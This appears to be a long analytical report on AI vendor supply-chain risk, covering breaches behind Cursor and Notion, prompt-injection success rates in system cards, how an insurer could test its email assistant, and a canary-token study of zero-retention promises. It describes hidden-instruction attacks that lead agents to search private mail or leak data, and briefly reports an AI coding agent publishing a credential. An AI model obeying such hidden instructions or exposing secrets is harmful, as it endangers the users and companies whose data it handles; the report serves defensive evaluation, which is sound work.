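Cursor's account describes a longer attack. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a read-only storage bucket, and the attacker obtained the key and copied data from the bucket. The bucket contained traces (records of work by coding agents), mostly from 2025, from users who had not turned on Privacy Mode. Cursor was allowed to use these traces for training. A small number of them still contained credentials, which the attacker used to enter online services used by Cursor's staff. There the attacker found archived source code, support emails and credentials that users had sent to the support team.

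On October 29, the attacker used another stolen credential to put altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on the server that supplied Cursor's marketplace. At most 5,000 users received a malicious copy. Cursor says that its main app and production systems were unaffected, and that the traces exposed data from fewer than 0.05% of users outside Privacy Mode.

The first key could only read files, so a review of its permissions would have shown that it could not change anything at Cursor. But those files contained other credentials, and one theft led to another. The column for "what else those credentials open" therefore has to include any passwords and keys stored in the data.

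Notion learned of its loss in stages. On November 2, Fireworks reported that a small dataset had been accessed. Notion found that it contained synthetic test data and no customer data. Notion disconnected its systems the next morning and deleted everything it had at Fireworks on November 4. On November 6, Fireworks warned that the attackers might have reached customers' data. Notion received the affected dataset from Fireworks on November 8, examined it, and found transcripts of chats used for Insights.

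The breach affected fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces. For the vast majority of these, the transcripts had no label showing who wrote them or which workspace they came from, though the text of a chat can still reveal its author. Notion advised affected customers to replace any credentials they had pasted into the assistant. Gonzales (2026) reports in *Notion Breach Fallout* that the company later found exposed API keys for third-party services.

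Fireworks had also promised Notion not to keep its data. *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Notion as saying that "data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used." *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the November update, reports Fireworks' position that its inference service stores nothing by default and that there was no evidence it had leaked prompts or answers. These statements are hard to reconcile unless Fireworks did not count the stored transcripts as inference traffic, and the public accounts don't settle the question.

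All three customers trace their incidents to Fireworks, but as David points out, no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all of them. Uber's dates fit the first intrusion. Cursor doesn't say when the attacker obtained its key, and Notion doesn't say which intrusion exposed its transcripts.

### What the customers could have found beforehand

All three could have found out what an attacker would gain by getting into Fireworks, much of it from their own records, even though none of them could have predicted how the attacker would get in.

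Stored secrets are the clearest example. A developer who sets up an evaluation job may paste in a key so that the test can call another service, and the key stays there after the test. Attackers were looking for such keys in October. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) counted at least nine AI platforms that disclosed incidents that month, and later added three more. In all the public reports, attackers searched for stored environment variables, especially those that give access to AI models. Read and McCarthy work for Wiz, which sells cloud security, but they also had evidence from misused keys.

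Read and McCarthy traced two cases to one of these vendor breaches. In both, someone tested the stolen keys within 30 minutes of the reported theft. A thief later used one key to make about 800,000 calls to models on Amazon's cloud in 30 hours. The key's permissions let the thief spread requests across regions, so Amazon's limits slowed only about 6% of them. A key restricted to one region and one model would have been much less useful to the thief. Greig quotes incident responders at Mandiant who have seen fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day.

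A vendor is unlikely to detect a breach and warn its customers within half an hour. Uber waited three days for a warning after Fireworks noticed the misuse. Restrictions set in advance, such as limiting a key to the vendor's own network addresses, don't depend on a warning. Cursor says it has since expanded such restrictions across its service providers where possible.

Fireworks also held or could reach data from Cursor and Notion that was not needed to answer user requests. Cursor kept the traces for historical analysis, and Notion's transcripts supported a usage report. Such data tends to accumulate because users don't notice if it disappears. Anyone mapping which companies see the text should ask separately about test sets, training data and usage statistics, since the answer to "do you store our prompts?" may cover only the live service.

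Some buyers use commercial security ratings instead of drawing a map. Companies such as Black Kite rate suppliers by examining what is visible from the internet. These companies profit when buyers worry about their suppliers. Their method also can't reveal a key in an evaluation job or a folder of old transcripts, which were central to the Fireworks case. A rating might help a buyer with 50 suppliers decide which to examine first.

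A small organisation doesn't have the staff time to investigate every company behind every product. Even without the vendor's cooperation, it can still list the credentials it has issued, remove unused ones and restrict the rest. Of the three customers, Cursor would probably have gained most from this, because the damage in its case spread through one credential after another.

### A map of the insurer's assistant

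Suppose the insurer draws its map before limiting the assistant's search tool. The contract names the product vendor, a router, an inference provider and a cloud host. The vendor holds an access token that lets the assistant search the insurer's 40,000 stored messages.

The insurer checks the mail server's log to see where the token is being used. On a typical day, 4,000 searches come from the vendor's network and 40 from addresses that belong to a company the insurer has never heard of.

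The vendor explains that this company tests the assistant's quality. The company receives a random 1% of incoming emails, or 100 a day, and runs the assistant on them again. It keeps each email for 90 days, so it has about 9,000 of the insurer's emails at any time. It also has a copy of the search token, because the tests would not be realistic without the search tool.

| Company | Text it receives | Credentials it holds | What they open | Who can cut it off | Does the contract name it? |
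|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product vendor | All 10,000 emails a day | Search token, key for opening tickets | 40,000 stored messages, the ticket system | The insurer | Yes |
| Router | Every prompt and answer, including search results | The vendor's keys for the inference provider | Use of models at the vendor's expense | The vendor | Yes |
| Inference provider | The same prompts | None belonging to the insurer | Nothing at the insurer | The vendor | Yes |
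| Cloud host | Everything the vendor stores | Control of the machines that hold the token and key | The same as the vendor's | The vendor, by moving elsewhere | Yes |
| Testing company | 100 emails a day, about 9,000 in store | A copy of the search token | 40,000 stored messages | The insurer can cancel the token, but only the vendor can stop the copies | No |
| Ticket-software supplier | Every ticket, which a new AI feature summarises | Its own administrator access | All past tickets | The insurer, by turning off the feature | A separate contract, older than the feature |

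A thief who broke into the testing company would get the 9,000 emails and could then use the token to search all 40,000 stored messages. The insurer could cancel the token, but that would also stop the assistant's searches, which use the same token. Staff might hesitate to do that if they had only a vague first warning like the one Notion received on November 2.

The insurer can solve this problem by issuing a second token for testing. This token would open only a mailbox of 200 invented messages and work only from the testing company's network addresses. The insurer would also cancel the original token and give the vendor a new one. Staff could then cut off the testing company's access within minutes without affecting the assistant. The insurer still couldn't delete the 9,000 copied emails itself and would have to ask the vendor to have them deleted.

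## Measuring resistance to hidden instructions

An attacker who can email the insurer but doesn't have its search token has to get the model to search the insurer's messages. Several vendors publish success rates for such attacks, often in a system card, which is a developer's report on a model's tested abilities, risks and safeguards. These rates are useful evidence of how well a model resists hidden instructions, but they depend so much on the design of the test that they mean little without a description of it.

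### Nine rates for one model

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 shows how much they can vary. The table gives that one product's success rates per attempt.

| Task | Attacks | Injection filters off | Injection filters on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, tool use and on-screen work | 1,804 fixed attacks from public competitions | 0.1% | Not reported |
| On-screen work | Automated attacker, optimised on the 14 test scenarios | 0.07% | 0.07% |
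| Web browsing | Professional testers' attacks, developed on an older model | 2.64% | 0% |
| Coding | Automated attacker, trained on the 40 test scenarios | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding | A stronger version of that attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% |

In on-screen work, the model looks at a computer's screen and operates its mouse and keyboard. Anthropic could advertise a rate of 0% and a competitor could reply with 57%, and both figures would be true.

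The two coding rows differ only in the attacker. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, used an automated attacker called Shade, which learns which attacks work, to make 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. The company then trained a stronger version for longer, on a wider range of attacks, and ran it on the same scenarios. Against another model, Claude Opus 5, the attack success rate rose from 2.68% to 90.93%. The lower figure therefore reflected the first attacker's limits as well as the model's strength. Adaptive attackers, who revise their attacks after seeing what fails, have beaten many published defences.

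Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as a stress test rather than a forecast, because Shade practised on the test scenarios. Real attackers usually don't know how a company has set up its assistant, and each failed attempt increases the chance that someone notices them. This is a fair point about a tool a company built for itself, but it is weaker for a product with thousands of customers, where an attacker can practise out of the insurer's sight.

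The filters in the last column inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. They reduced the stronger attacker's success rate from 57% to 13%, though the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. They made no difference in on-screen work. For web browsing, Anthropic added a second filter that blocks dangerous actions, and all 1,100 attempts failed. Anthropic runs the injection filters in many of its products, and they are always on in Claude Cowork. An insurer that builds its own application on the bare model should ask whether the filters are included.

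Resistance also depends on the task, in ways that buyers can't easily predict. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's February 2026 card, reported that hidden instructions failed against Claude Opus 4.6 in all 200 attempts in a coding environment, but that a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time in on-screen work. The September card showed the opposite pattern for Fable 5.1, with Shade succeeding far more often in coding than in on-screen work.

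A low attack success rate can also hide a model's failure to do its work. The security company Reco attacked Claude Fable 5 and the older Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them nearly identical safety scores. Fable 5 returned an empty response 61% of the time, compared with 1% for Opus 4.8, which usually explained what it had noticed and declined. Empty responses and explained refusals both count as successful resistance. But an email assistant that returns nothing has not checked the email, so a buyer should also ask how often the model completed its legitimate task while under attack.

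### Which model answered

Fable 5.1 has safeguards against people who want help with hacking or biological weapons. When the hacking safeguard triggers, Opus 4.8 can answer instead. In the first coding test, Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the valid responses. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests it handled and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered. In the test with the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of the requests, and every successful attack was on one of those.

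The 57% in the table therefore mainly measures Opus 4.8. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the same attacks, because the safeguard determined which requests Fable 5.1 answered, and those may have contained easier attacks. Customers also can't dismiss the figure, because someone who uses Fable 5.1 to examine malware is likely to trigger the hacking safeguard often and would then get the older model for much of the work. The older model did no worse on the fixed attacks from the competitions, which succeeded 0.06% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.07% against Fable 5.1.

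Even two figures for the same model on the same kind of task can differ. Citing the June card for Fable 5, the consultancy Digital Applied (2026) reports a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks on coding, with 200 attempts per scenario. The September card reports 9.70% for the same model without injection filters, also with 200 attempts per scenario. Opus 4.8 served 99% of the requests in the September test, but that can't fully explain the difference, because Opus 4.8's own rate in the June card was only 2.09%. The two tests may have used different settings. Gray Swan also found that earlier cards mislabelled tests as "without thinking" when the newer models had been able to reason before answering.

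A customer can ask the vendor to state the test conditions in writing: the attacks, the number of attempts, whether the attacker could adapt, the filters, the tools, and which model answered. If the vendor can't say which model answered, the reported rate may not apply to the product the customer is buying.

### From one attempt to a hundred

The rate for a single attempt understates the risk from someone who can send many emails. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

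1 − (1 − p)^k.

Here (1 − p)^k is the chance that every attempt fails. With p = 0.5% and k = 100, the chance of at least one success is 39%. An attacker could send the insurer five emails a day at almost no cost, reaching 100 emails in 20 days. After 139 emails, the attacker would have an even chance of at least one success.

Some situations are much easier to attack than others, which is the main reason real attempts are not independent. Suppose a test covers 40 tasks, and the model resists every attack in 39 of them but fails 20% of the time in the last, for an average rate of 0.5%. Applying the formula to that average gives a success in 39% of the tasks after 100 attempts per task, but the attacker would succeed in only one task, or 2.5%. A customer whose assistant performs that task would almost certainly be attacked successfully.

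In the published results, repeated attempts also succeed less often overall than they would if each attempt were independent. Against Opus 5 with injection filters on, the first version of Shade succeeded in 0.39% of its attempts. If its 200 attempts per scenario had been independent, it should have broken about 54% of the scenarios, but it broke 11 of 40, or 28%. For Opus 4.6 in on-screen work, a rate of 17.8% per attempt would make success almost certain within 200 independent attempts, but VentureBeat reports a success rate of 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards.

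Other kinds of dependence work in the attacker's favour. An attacker who learns from each failure is more likely to succeed on the fiftieth attempt than on the first, and a text that works once will probably work again, on the same customer and on others. But a customer or vendor who notices the early attempts can block the sender. The formula is a reasonable first estimate when a buyer has only an average rate, but results broken down by scenario are more informative, and the insurer should look for the scenario most like its own.

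Even a very low p gives a patient attacker some chance. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, Gray Swan, NVIDIA and several universities, argues that making models more robust is not enough alone. It proposes treating the model as untrusted and enforcing security rules in the system around it. For the insurer, the difference between rates of 0.5% and 0.1% would matter less than whether the assistant can search stored messages while it reads a stranger's email.

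### What four vendors publish

OpenAI separates indirect injection from direct injection, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions. On October 7, it published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a system card for two of its models. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, so its failure rates were 0.01% and 2.87%. The second rate is almost 300 times the first, and it is the one that matters for the insurer because strangers who email the insurer use the indirect route.

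Sol's predecessor did slightly worse. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives failure rates for GPT-5.6 Sol of about 0.05% on direct attacks and 3.77% on indirect ones. If OpenAI used comparable tests in both cards, the success rate of indirect attacks fell by about a quarter between August and October. TechRepublic notes that these percentages measure how often attacks succeeded in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in a customer's system.

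The direct attacks on GPT-5.6 came from an automated attacker that OpenAI describes in *GPT-Red* (2026). OpenAI built it partly because its latest models scored too well on the commonly used robustness tests for those tests to reveal much. The company also uses GPT-Red to find and fix weaknesses before wider release. Customers benefit from these fixes, but the fixes may also make the published rate suggest more resistance than the model would have against an unfamiliar attacker.

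The closest comparable figure for Google comes from a competitor, Anthropic, whose card includes results on Gray Swan's benchmark for models from several developers. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash did best among the models from companies other than Anthropic. An attacker had a 9.2% chance of success against it within 15 attempts, compared with 1.0% against Fable 5.1.

For Microsoft 365 Copilot, the nearest evidence of resistance to hidden instructions is the yes-or-no injection field in the customer's audit log. A customer can count the attacks that Microsoft's detector caught, but can't calculate a success rate without knowing how many it missed. A system card for the underlying model wouldn't provide Copilot's rate either, because it doesn't cover what Copilot adds to that model.

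| Product | Published evidence | Who ran the test | Obstacle to comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% within 15 attempts | Gray Swan, in Anthropic's card | Injection filters off, and an older model gave some answers |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.87% of indirect attacks, according to Cross | OpenAI | OpenAI's own attacks and environments |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% within 15 attempts | Gray Swan, in Anthropic's card | Public service, which may include extra filters |
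| Microsoft 365 Copilot | A yes-or-no field for each document | Microsoft's detector, on the customer's traffic | No count of undetected attacks |

Only the Claude and Gemini rows come from the same test, so the table does not support ranking GPT-6 Sol above or below either of them. OpenAI's 2.87% is an average over attempts, while the other two figures are probabilities over 15 attempts, measured with different attacks.

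The models also change quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 on November 9, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of its system card, lists a section on prompt injection in its contents. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17. A buyer in December should start with these newer cards, then check which version the product it is considering uses. It should also check that any figure it takes comes from the right part of the card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, lists jailbreaks and prompt injection separately in its contents, and a low jailbreak rate doesn't show how the model handles a hostile email.

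### Competitions and government tests

Gray Swan created its benchmark with several model developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The company runs public competitions in which people try to write hidden instructions that work on leading models. It removed duplicate entries and selected 1,804 attacks that transferred well between models. It then tested them in 37 scenarios in which a successful attack would cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying data or moving money.

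*How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* (Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) reports one of these competitions. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. To succeed, an attacker had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it in its reply to the user. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those models are now old, but the competition shows how often attacks can succeed when hundreds of people can see their results and try again.

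The benchmark reuses attacks from such competitions, which makes it cheaper to repeat but biases it against the models that competitors targeted. Those models tend to do worse because the attacks were written for them, so Anthropic's card leaves them out. The remaining results show a large improvement among Anthropic's models. An attacker's chance of success within 15 attempts was 6.5% against Fable 5, 4.8% against Opus 5 and 1.0% against Fable 5.1. Against most models from other developers, it was between 24% and 53%.

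These numbers are good evidence that the choice of vendor matters and that vendors can make known attacks much less likely to work, but they are weaker evidence about new attacks. Opus 5 did better than Fable 5 on the benchmark and against the first version of Shade, but slightly worse against the stronger version. Outside testers also depend on the access a vendor gives them. Anthropic now requires them to leave its misuse safeguards on, so their results are closer to what customers experience, but they can no longer measure the newest model without those safeguards.

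In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, which later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The institute tested an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the best of the new attacks that red-teamers wrote for this model succeeded 81% of the time. In another test, repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have risen to almost 100%, so the attacks evidently kept failing on some tasks.

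In September 2025, the Center reported that agents built on the Chinese model DeepSeek R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on the American models it tested. The US government has an interest in that result, and all of the models have successors. But the Center tested every model with the same procedure, whereas the results in separate system cards come from different procedures.

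Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe types of attacker that help decide which of these tests is relevant. One can only send prompts and read the answers, another can make many queries and improve the attack after each response, and a third controls outside content such as emails or PDFs. The types overlap, since the same person may practise on their own account and then plant the finished text in an email. The insurer should therefore give more weight to tests of indirect attacks by adaptive attackers than to tests that use a long list of published prompts.

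### Testing the insurer's assistant

A published rate does not reflect the insurer's own instructions, tools, or typical emails. The insurer can test with these itself once it has the vendor's written permission. Without permission, the test might violate the vendor's terms, or the vendor might mistake it for a real attack and suspend the account.

The test emails should include attachments and take the same route as real ones, through the ordinary mail filter to an assistant with its usual permissions. The test shouldn't expose real customers' data, so the insurer could reuse the mailbox of 200 invented messages that it created for the testing company. It could also plant a canary token there, a unique fake credential or web address that alerts its owner when anyone uses it.

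Testers should score what the assistant does rather than what it writes, because a model may write that it has noticed a suspicious instruction and still run the requested search, or say it will copy a message and never call the tool. The insurer can count an attack as successful if the assistant searches for something the email gave it no reason to look for, puts an invented customer's details in a ticket, or passes a malicious email because of the hidden text.

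The last of these needs a comparison, because the assistant already misses 5% of malicious emails and would probably pass about 15 of the 300 with no hidden instruction. The testers can send each email with and without the hidden text and measure the difference. They should count empty answers and refusals separately, as the Reco results suggest.

If the insurer runs 300 trials and no attack succeeds, the true success rate could still be above zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the success rate at which 300 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^300 = 0.05 gives a bound just under 1%. For other sample sizes, the bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials. The table lists these bounds, and the chance that an attacker with exactly that success rate would succeed at least once in 100 independent attempts.

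| Trials without a success | 95% upper bound | Chance of a success in 100 attempts at that rate | Approximate vendor charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Almost 100% | $2 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% | $7 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% | $20 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% | $66 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% | $197 |

The charges are based on the insurer's price of six to seven cents an email. Writing varied attacks and checking the results would cost far more than the emails. A clean result from 300 trials is useful, but the true success rate could still be high enough that a persistent attacker would probably succeed.

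The bound also applies only to the kinds of attack tested, and repeating an attack provides less information than trying a new one. Suppose the 300 trials consist of 30 hidden texts, each sent ten times. The repeats are necessary because a model can respond differently to the same email. But if all 300 attempts fail, the insurer has tested only 30 texts, so the upper bound on the share of similar texts that work reliably is closer to 9.5% than to 1%.

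Suppose instead that six of the 300 trials succeed, all with the same text hidden in a PDF. The overall rate is 2%, but that text worked in six of its ten trials. An attacker who found it and sent it twice would have about an 84% chance of succeeding at least once. The insurer should report results for each text as well as the average, and treat one text that works repeatedly as a serious finding.

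Small tests are a poor way to choose between products. If attacks succeed in three of 300 trials on one product and none of 300 on another, the difference could easily be chance. With two equally weak products, three successes would all fall on the same one a quarter of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the first product's attack success rate runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%. The insurer would need a larger test, or a much larger difference, to justify paying extra for the second product.

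A fixed set of attacks also misses what an adaptive attacker would do. After the 300 trials, the insurer could give a skilled tester two days to rewrite the attacks that failed, perhaps with help from another model. The upper bound doesn't apply to these new attempts, because each depends on the earlier ones. If the tester succeeds, the insurer has an example of a weakness to fix and report to the vendor. If not, the insurer has learned that two days of one person's work weren't enough, which is useful but is little evidence of what a well-funded group could do in a month.

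The insurer should keep the test emails and run them again whenever the vendor changes the model or the insurer changes its instructions or tools. It shouldn't publish them or give them all to the vendor, because a vendor that trains on them could improve the next result without making the model more resistant to other hidden instructions.

### How much vendors should disclose

Many of the gaps in this evidence exist because vendors keep details of their tests and defences private. An attacker who knew a filter's exact rules and thresholds could practise against a copy of it, and the details may also help competitors. When Anthropic requested an internal review of its card's alignment chapter, it wrote that it didn't want to reveal competitively sensitive information, "call undue attention to misuse vectors" or publish claims it hadn't substantiated. The request concerned a different chapter,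 but the same reasons apply to defences against hidden instructions.

*Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) gives the vendors some support. It reviews research on models whose developers publish everything, including the weights, the training data and the training process. Programmers can read open-source software and fix the flaws they find, but a language model's weights don't show in any readable way how it will behave, and there is no simple, reliable way to patch a model. Attackers can also use the published weights to improve their attacks. The paper concludes that full openness may currently help attackers more than users expect, but that better tools could change this.

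The argument against secrecy is that it keeps customers from comparing products and gives vendors less reason to compete on security. If three vendors report attack success rates that can't be compared, a buyer may end up choosing on price. According to Zingg and colleagues, users of a closed model can check it only from outside, for example by studying its answers or repeating benchmarks. They have to trust that the vendor serves the model it advertises and that updates won't change its behaviour.

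The argument for secrecy is much stronger for a vendor's defences, such as a filter's rules, than for the conditions and results of its tests, which are most of what a buyer needs. Attackers would gain little from knowing the number of attempts, the type of attacker, whether the filters were on or which model answered. Anthropic published all of these for Fable 5.1, along with a 57% success rate that a more cautious company might have left out. A vendor can also show a working attack to a trusted tester under a confidentiality agreement.

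The Foundation Model Transparency Index is one of two public indexes that measure how much companies disclose. Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile it, scoring developers out of 100 on what they reveal about training data, computing power, risks, use and other matters. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, although the researchers had changed some of the criteria and added new companies. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The scores measure disclosure, not security, so a company could score high while selling a model that is easy to mislead.

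The AI Agent Index is closer to what the insurer is buying, because it covers finished products that can act on a user's behalf. For the 2025 edition, its researchers examined 30 agents, using public information and correspondence with the developers. They found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 agents and no information about outside testing for 23. For most of those agents, a buyer would have had to ask the vendor for an attack success rate or run its own test.

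## Checking promises that prompts will not be kept

The insurer can test how its assistant responds to hidden instructions by watching what the assistant does, but it can't see what the vendor does with the 10,000 daily emails afterwards. Many vendors offer zero data retention, a promise not to store prompts and answers after serving a request. Customers mostly have to trust this promise. In November 2026 the security company Dragos published a study that tested it from outside and found several cases where the promise had not protected the text.

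### What the promise covers

*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) defines zero data retention as a company not routinely storing prompts and responses after processing a request. The word "routinely" allows exceptions, and the promise applies only once the request is finished. While the model is working, the vendor's computers hold the text in readable form, and anyone who controls them can copy it.

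The promise is still worth having. Suppose a thief spends two hours inside the vendor's systems. If the vendor keeps the insurer's emails for 30 days, the thief can take about 300,000 of them. If it keeps none, the thief can take only those that arrive during the two hours, or about 830.

The exceptions vary between vendors, and the insurer has to look for them in the contract and the documentation. Abuse monitoring is a common one, because a vendor that looks for criminals among its users may keep requests that seem suspicious. The insurer's requests are most likely to seem suspicious when they contain one of the 20 malicious emails it receives each day. Some of those emails will be replies to genuine correspondence that quote a real customer's details, so the vendor may keep those details too.

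A legal hold also overrides ordinary deletion. The vendor must keep text that may be evidence in a lawsuit until the case ends. Other exceptions come from features the customer has chosen. If the insurer uploads a claims manual for the assistant to consult, the vendor has to store the manual.

Vendors may also keep records that they don't count as prompts. The transcripts that Notion lost through Fireworks had been kept for a usage report. MiniMax, a Chinese model developer, took web addresses from requests marked for zero retention and stored those addresses in its security logs.

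The last gap is the chain of companies behind the vendor. HD Moore, who led the Dragos study, writes that "every hop can see the entire prompt and response", as quoted in the German blog post *Der Preis war nie das Modell* (2026). A privacy setting binds only the company that receives the request. Even if the insurer's inference provider stored nothing, the testing company would still have the 9,000 emails.

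### What companies offer

Several companies changed their retention terms in autumn 2026. The table combines details from *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (2026), a Chinese news report, and Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*.

| Company | Terms in late 2026 | What a customer still needs to ask |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Zero retention with automated safety checks, designed so that staff can complete a review without seeing the content | Which products and features qualify, and what remains after a check flags a request |
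| Anthropic | A scheme called EFS, which stores data in the customer's own cloud account under the customer's own keys | Whether the scheme has reached this customer yet, and what applies until it does |
| OpenRouter | Zero retention if the customer turns it on, while the default allows providers that may store data | Which providers are still eligible |
| Together AI | Zero retention by default for new accounts | What applies to older accounts |

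OpenAI and Anthropic are both trying to detect misuse while preserving privacy, but in different ways. Anthropic's scheme sends the results of automated monitoring straight to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read the text. Anthropic doesn't charge for the scheme, though the customer pays its cloud company for storage and traffic. The text still exists, so the insurer would have to protect it and decide when to delete it.

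OpenRouter also has an account setting that excludes providers that train on customers' text. It does not exclude providers that only store the text, though a customer could easily mistake it for a limit on storage.

### Two million prompts with fake secrets

Between July and November 2026, Moore's team at Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Moore (2026) published the results on November 19 in *Three breaches, endless leaks*. Every prompt contained canary tokens, such as a password, a unique web address, a reference to a private code repository or a key to an account on Amazon's cloud, AWS. The AWS keys worked, but the accounts were empty and recorded every attempt to use the keys.

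According to Faisal (2026), in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*, the team put each secret in one prompt to one provider and never reused the secret. If someone later tried it, the team could look up which prompt it came from. The team could also identify the model, the router and the privacy setting, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*.

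The most serious finding was that attackers were stealing data from three inference providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest theft began in mid-July. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, adds that the providers were processing real customers' requests alongside the decoys, so the attackers almost certainly copied the customers' requests too.

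In the largest theft, during a few short periods in late October, an attacker copied every request that Dragos sent to one provider, including a couple of hundred AWS keys. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), the thief tested some keys within hours, searched the accounts for files and more secrets, and tried to create new users to keep access. The keys were used in tens of thousands of calls to Amazon's systems. One attacker seems to have broken into two of the providers, because the same rented server used secrets from both.

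Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos concludes that the attacker was copying traffic where it first entered the provider's systems, though KBY Technologies points out that this is an interpretation, not a confirmed cause. If Dragos is right, a zero-retention setting could not have helped, because the theft happened before the provider had anything to delete. At the other two providers, some of the stolen requests had been marked for zero retention.

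Other prompts leaked without a break-in. One inference marketplace sends each request to the cheapest seller. Some sellers, who appeared to be individuals on home internet connections, offered models at the lowest price, turned on ordinary request logging and read the prompts they received. One of them, using a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and typed in login attempts by hand. One of the keys this person tested had reached the marketplace through a separate router, which was forwarding some of its customers' traffic there without telling them. The router's operator has since told Dragos that it stopped doing this.

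Dragos traced routes to find these hidden intermediaries. It included the address of an image on its own server in each request, so any system that fetched the image revealed where that system was. It also sent slightly faulty requests to trigger error messages. Each router wraps the error message it receives from the next company in its own, so the combined message exposes the chain. Of about 2,000 routes, several hundred included a system that Dragos couldn't identify. One seller was adding about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt.

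The study's third main finding is that, from July to October, a Chinese AI laboratory's systems opened the secret addresses in over half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models. Among prompts marked "no data collection" or zero retention, the share was about two-thirds. This also happened when Dragos sent prompts to American companies that resell the laboratory's models. In one case, somebody posted a secret address in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos had sent the prompt, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. One large American company was also still visiting a secret address more than two months after a single request to its search service.

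### How the companies explained it

On November 22 OpenRouter announced that it had removed three providers, taken 125 endpoints off its zero-retention list and notified all potentially affected customers. An endpoint is the connection through which a provider offers a particular model. According to OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), the company removed some of the 125 only as a precaution, so the number doesn't show how many were storing prompts. OpenRouter found no breach of its own systems. It plans to run similar tests continuously and requires validation before it puts an endpoint back on the list.

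Neither company named the three providers it meant, or said whether those OpenRouter removed were the ones where Dragos found thefts. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, reports that OpenRouter apparently removed Atlas Cloud, GMI Cloud and Phala. Several companies have published explanations, which Cornelißen and *Der Preis war nie das Modell* summarise.

| Company | Its explanation | Requests affected |
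|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent published a credential that opened a private store of prompt samples | Three models, mainly on June 24 and July 4, 8 and 14 |
| Phala | An attacker took over a server running without its full protections and could read requests in progress | One DeepSeek model through OpenRouter, October 21 to November 8 |
| Novita | A routing error sent some MiniMax requests to MiniMax's own service | No dates given |
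| StreamLake | A configuration error exposed requests to possible access or storage by third parties | Two MiniMax endpoints, before October 22 |
| MiniMax | A security monitor extracted web addresses from forwarded requests and opened some of them | Included requests marked for zero retention |

Together's case shows how prompts can accumulate outside the live service. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company had collected the prompt samples, with authorisation, during routine software testing. The data the intruder took included five of the researchers' decoy credentials.

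Not storing requests doesn't protect them from an attacker who can read them as they arrive. At Phala, an attacker with this access for a little over 18 days would have seen about 182,000 of the insurer's emails, even if Phala had deleted each one immediately.

MiniMax has received the most attention. Dragos's post didn't name the Chinese laboratory, but The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Dragos identified it as MiniMax. MiniMax says it has turned off the monitor on the forwarding routes it has confirmed and deleted the recorded addresses. It also says it found no evidence, in the requests it checked, that prompts or answers had reached third parties, apart from the opened addresses.

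This explanation fits much of what Dragos saw. Companies scan web addresses for malware, and a scanner might well ignore a privacy setting that its programmers never considered. The address that appeared in the workplace chat is harder to assess. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters, so whoever posted the full address must have found it in a stored copy. Dragos takes this as evidence of a stored prompt, but the address could also have come from a security log that contained only addresses. The people who opened the link may have been investigating Dragos's complaint.

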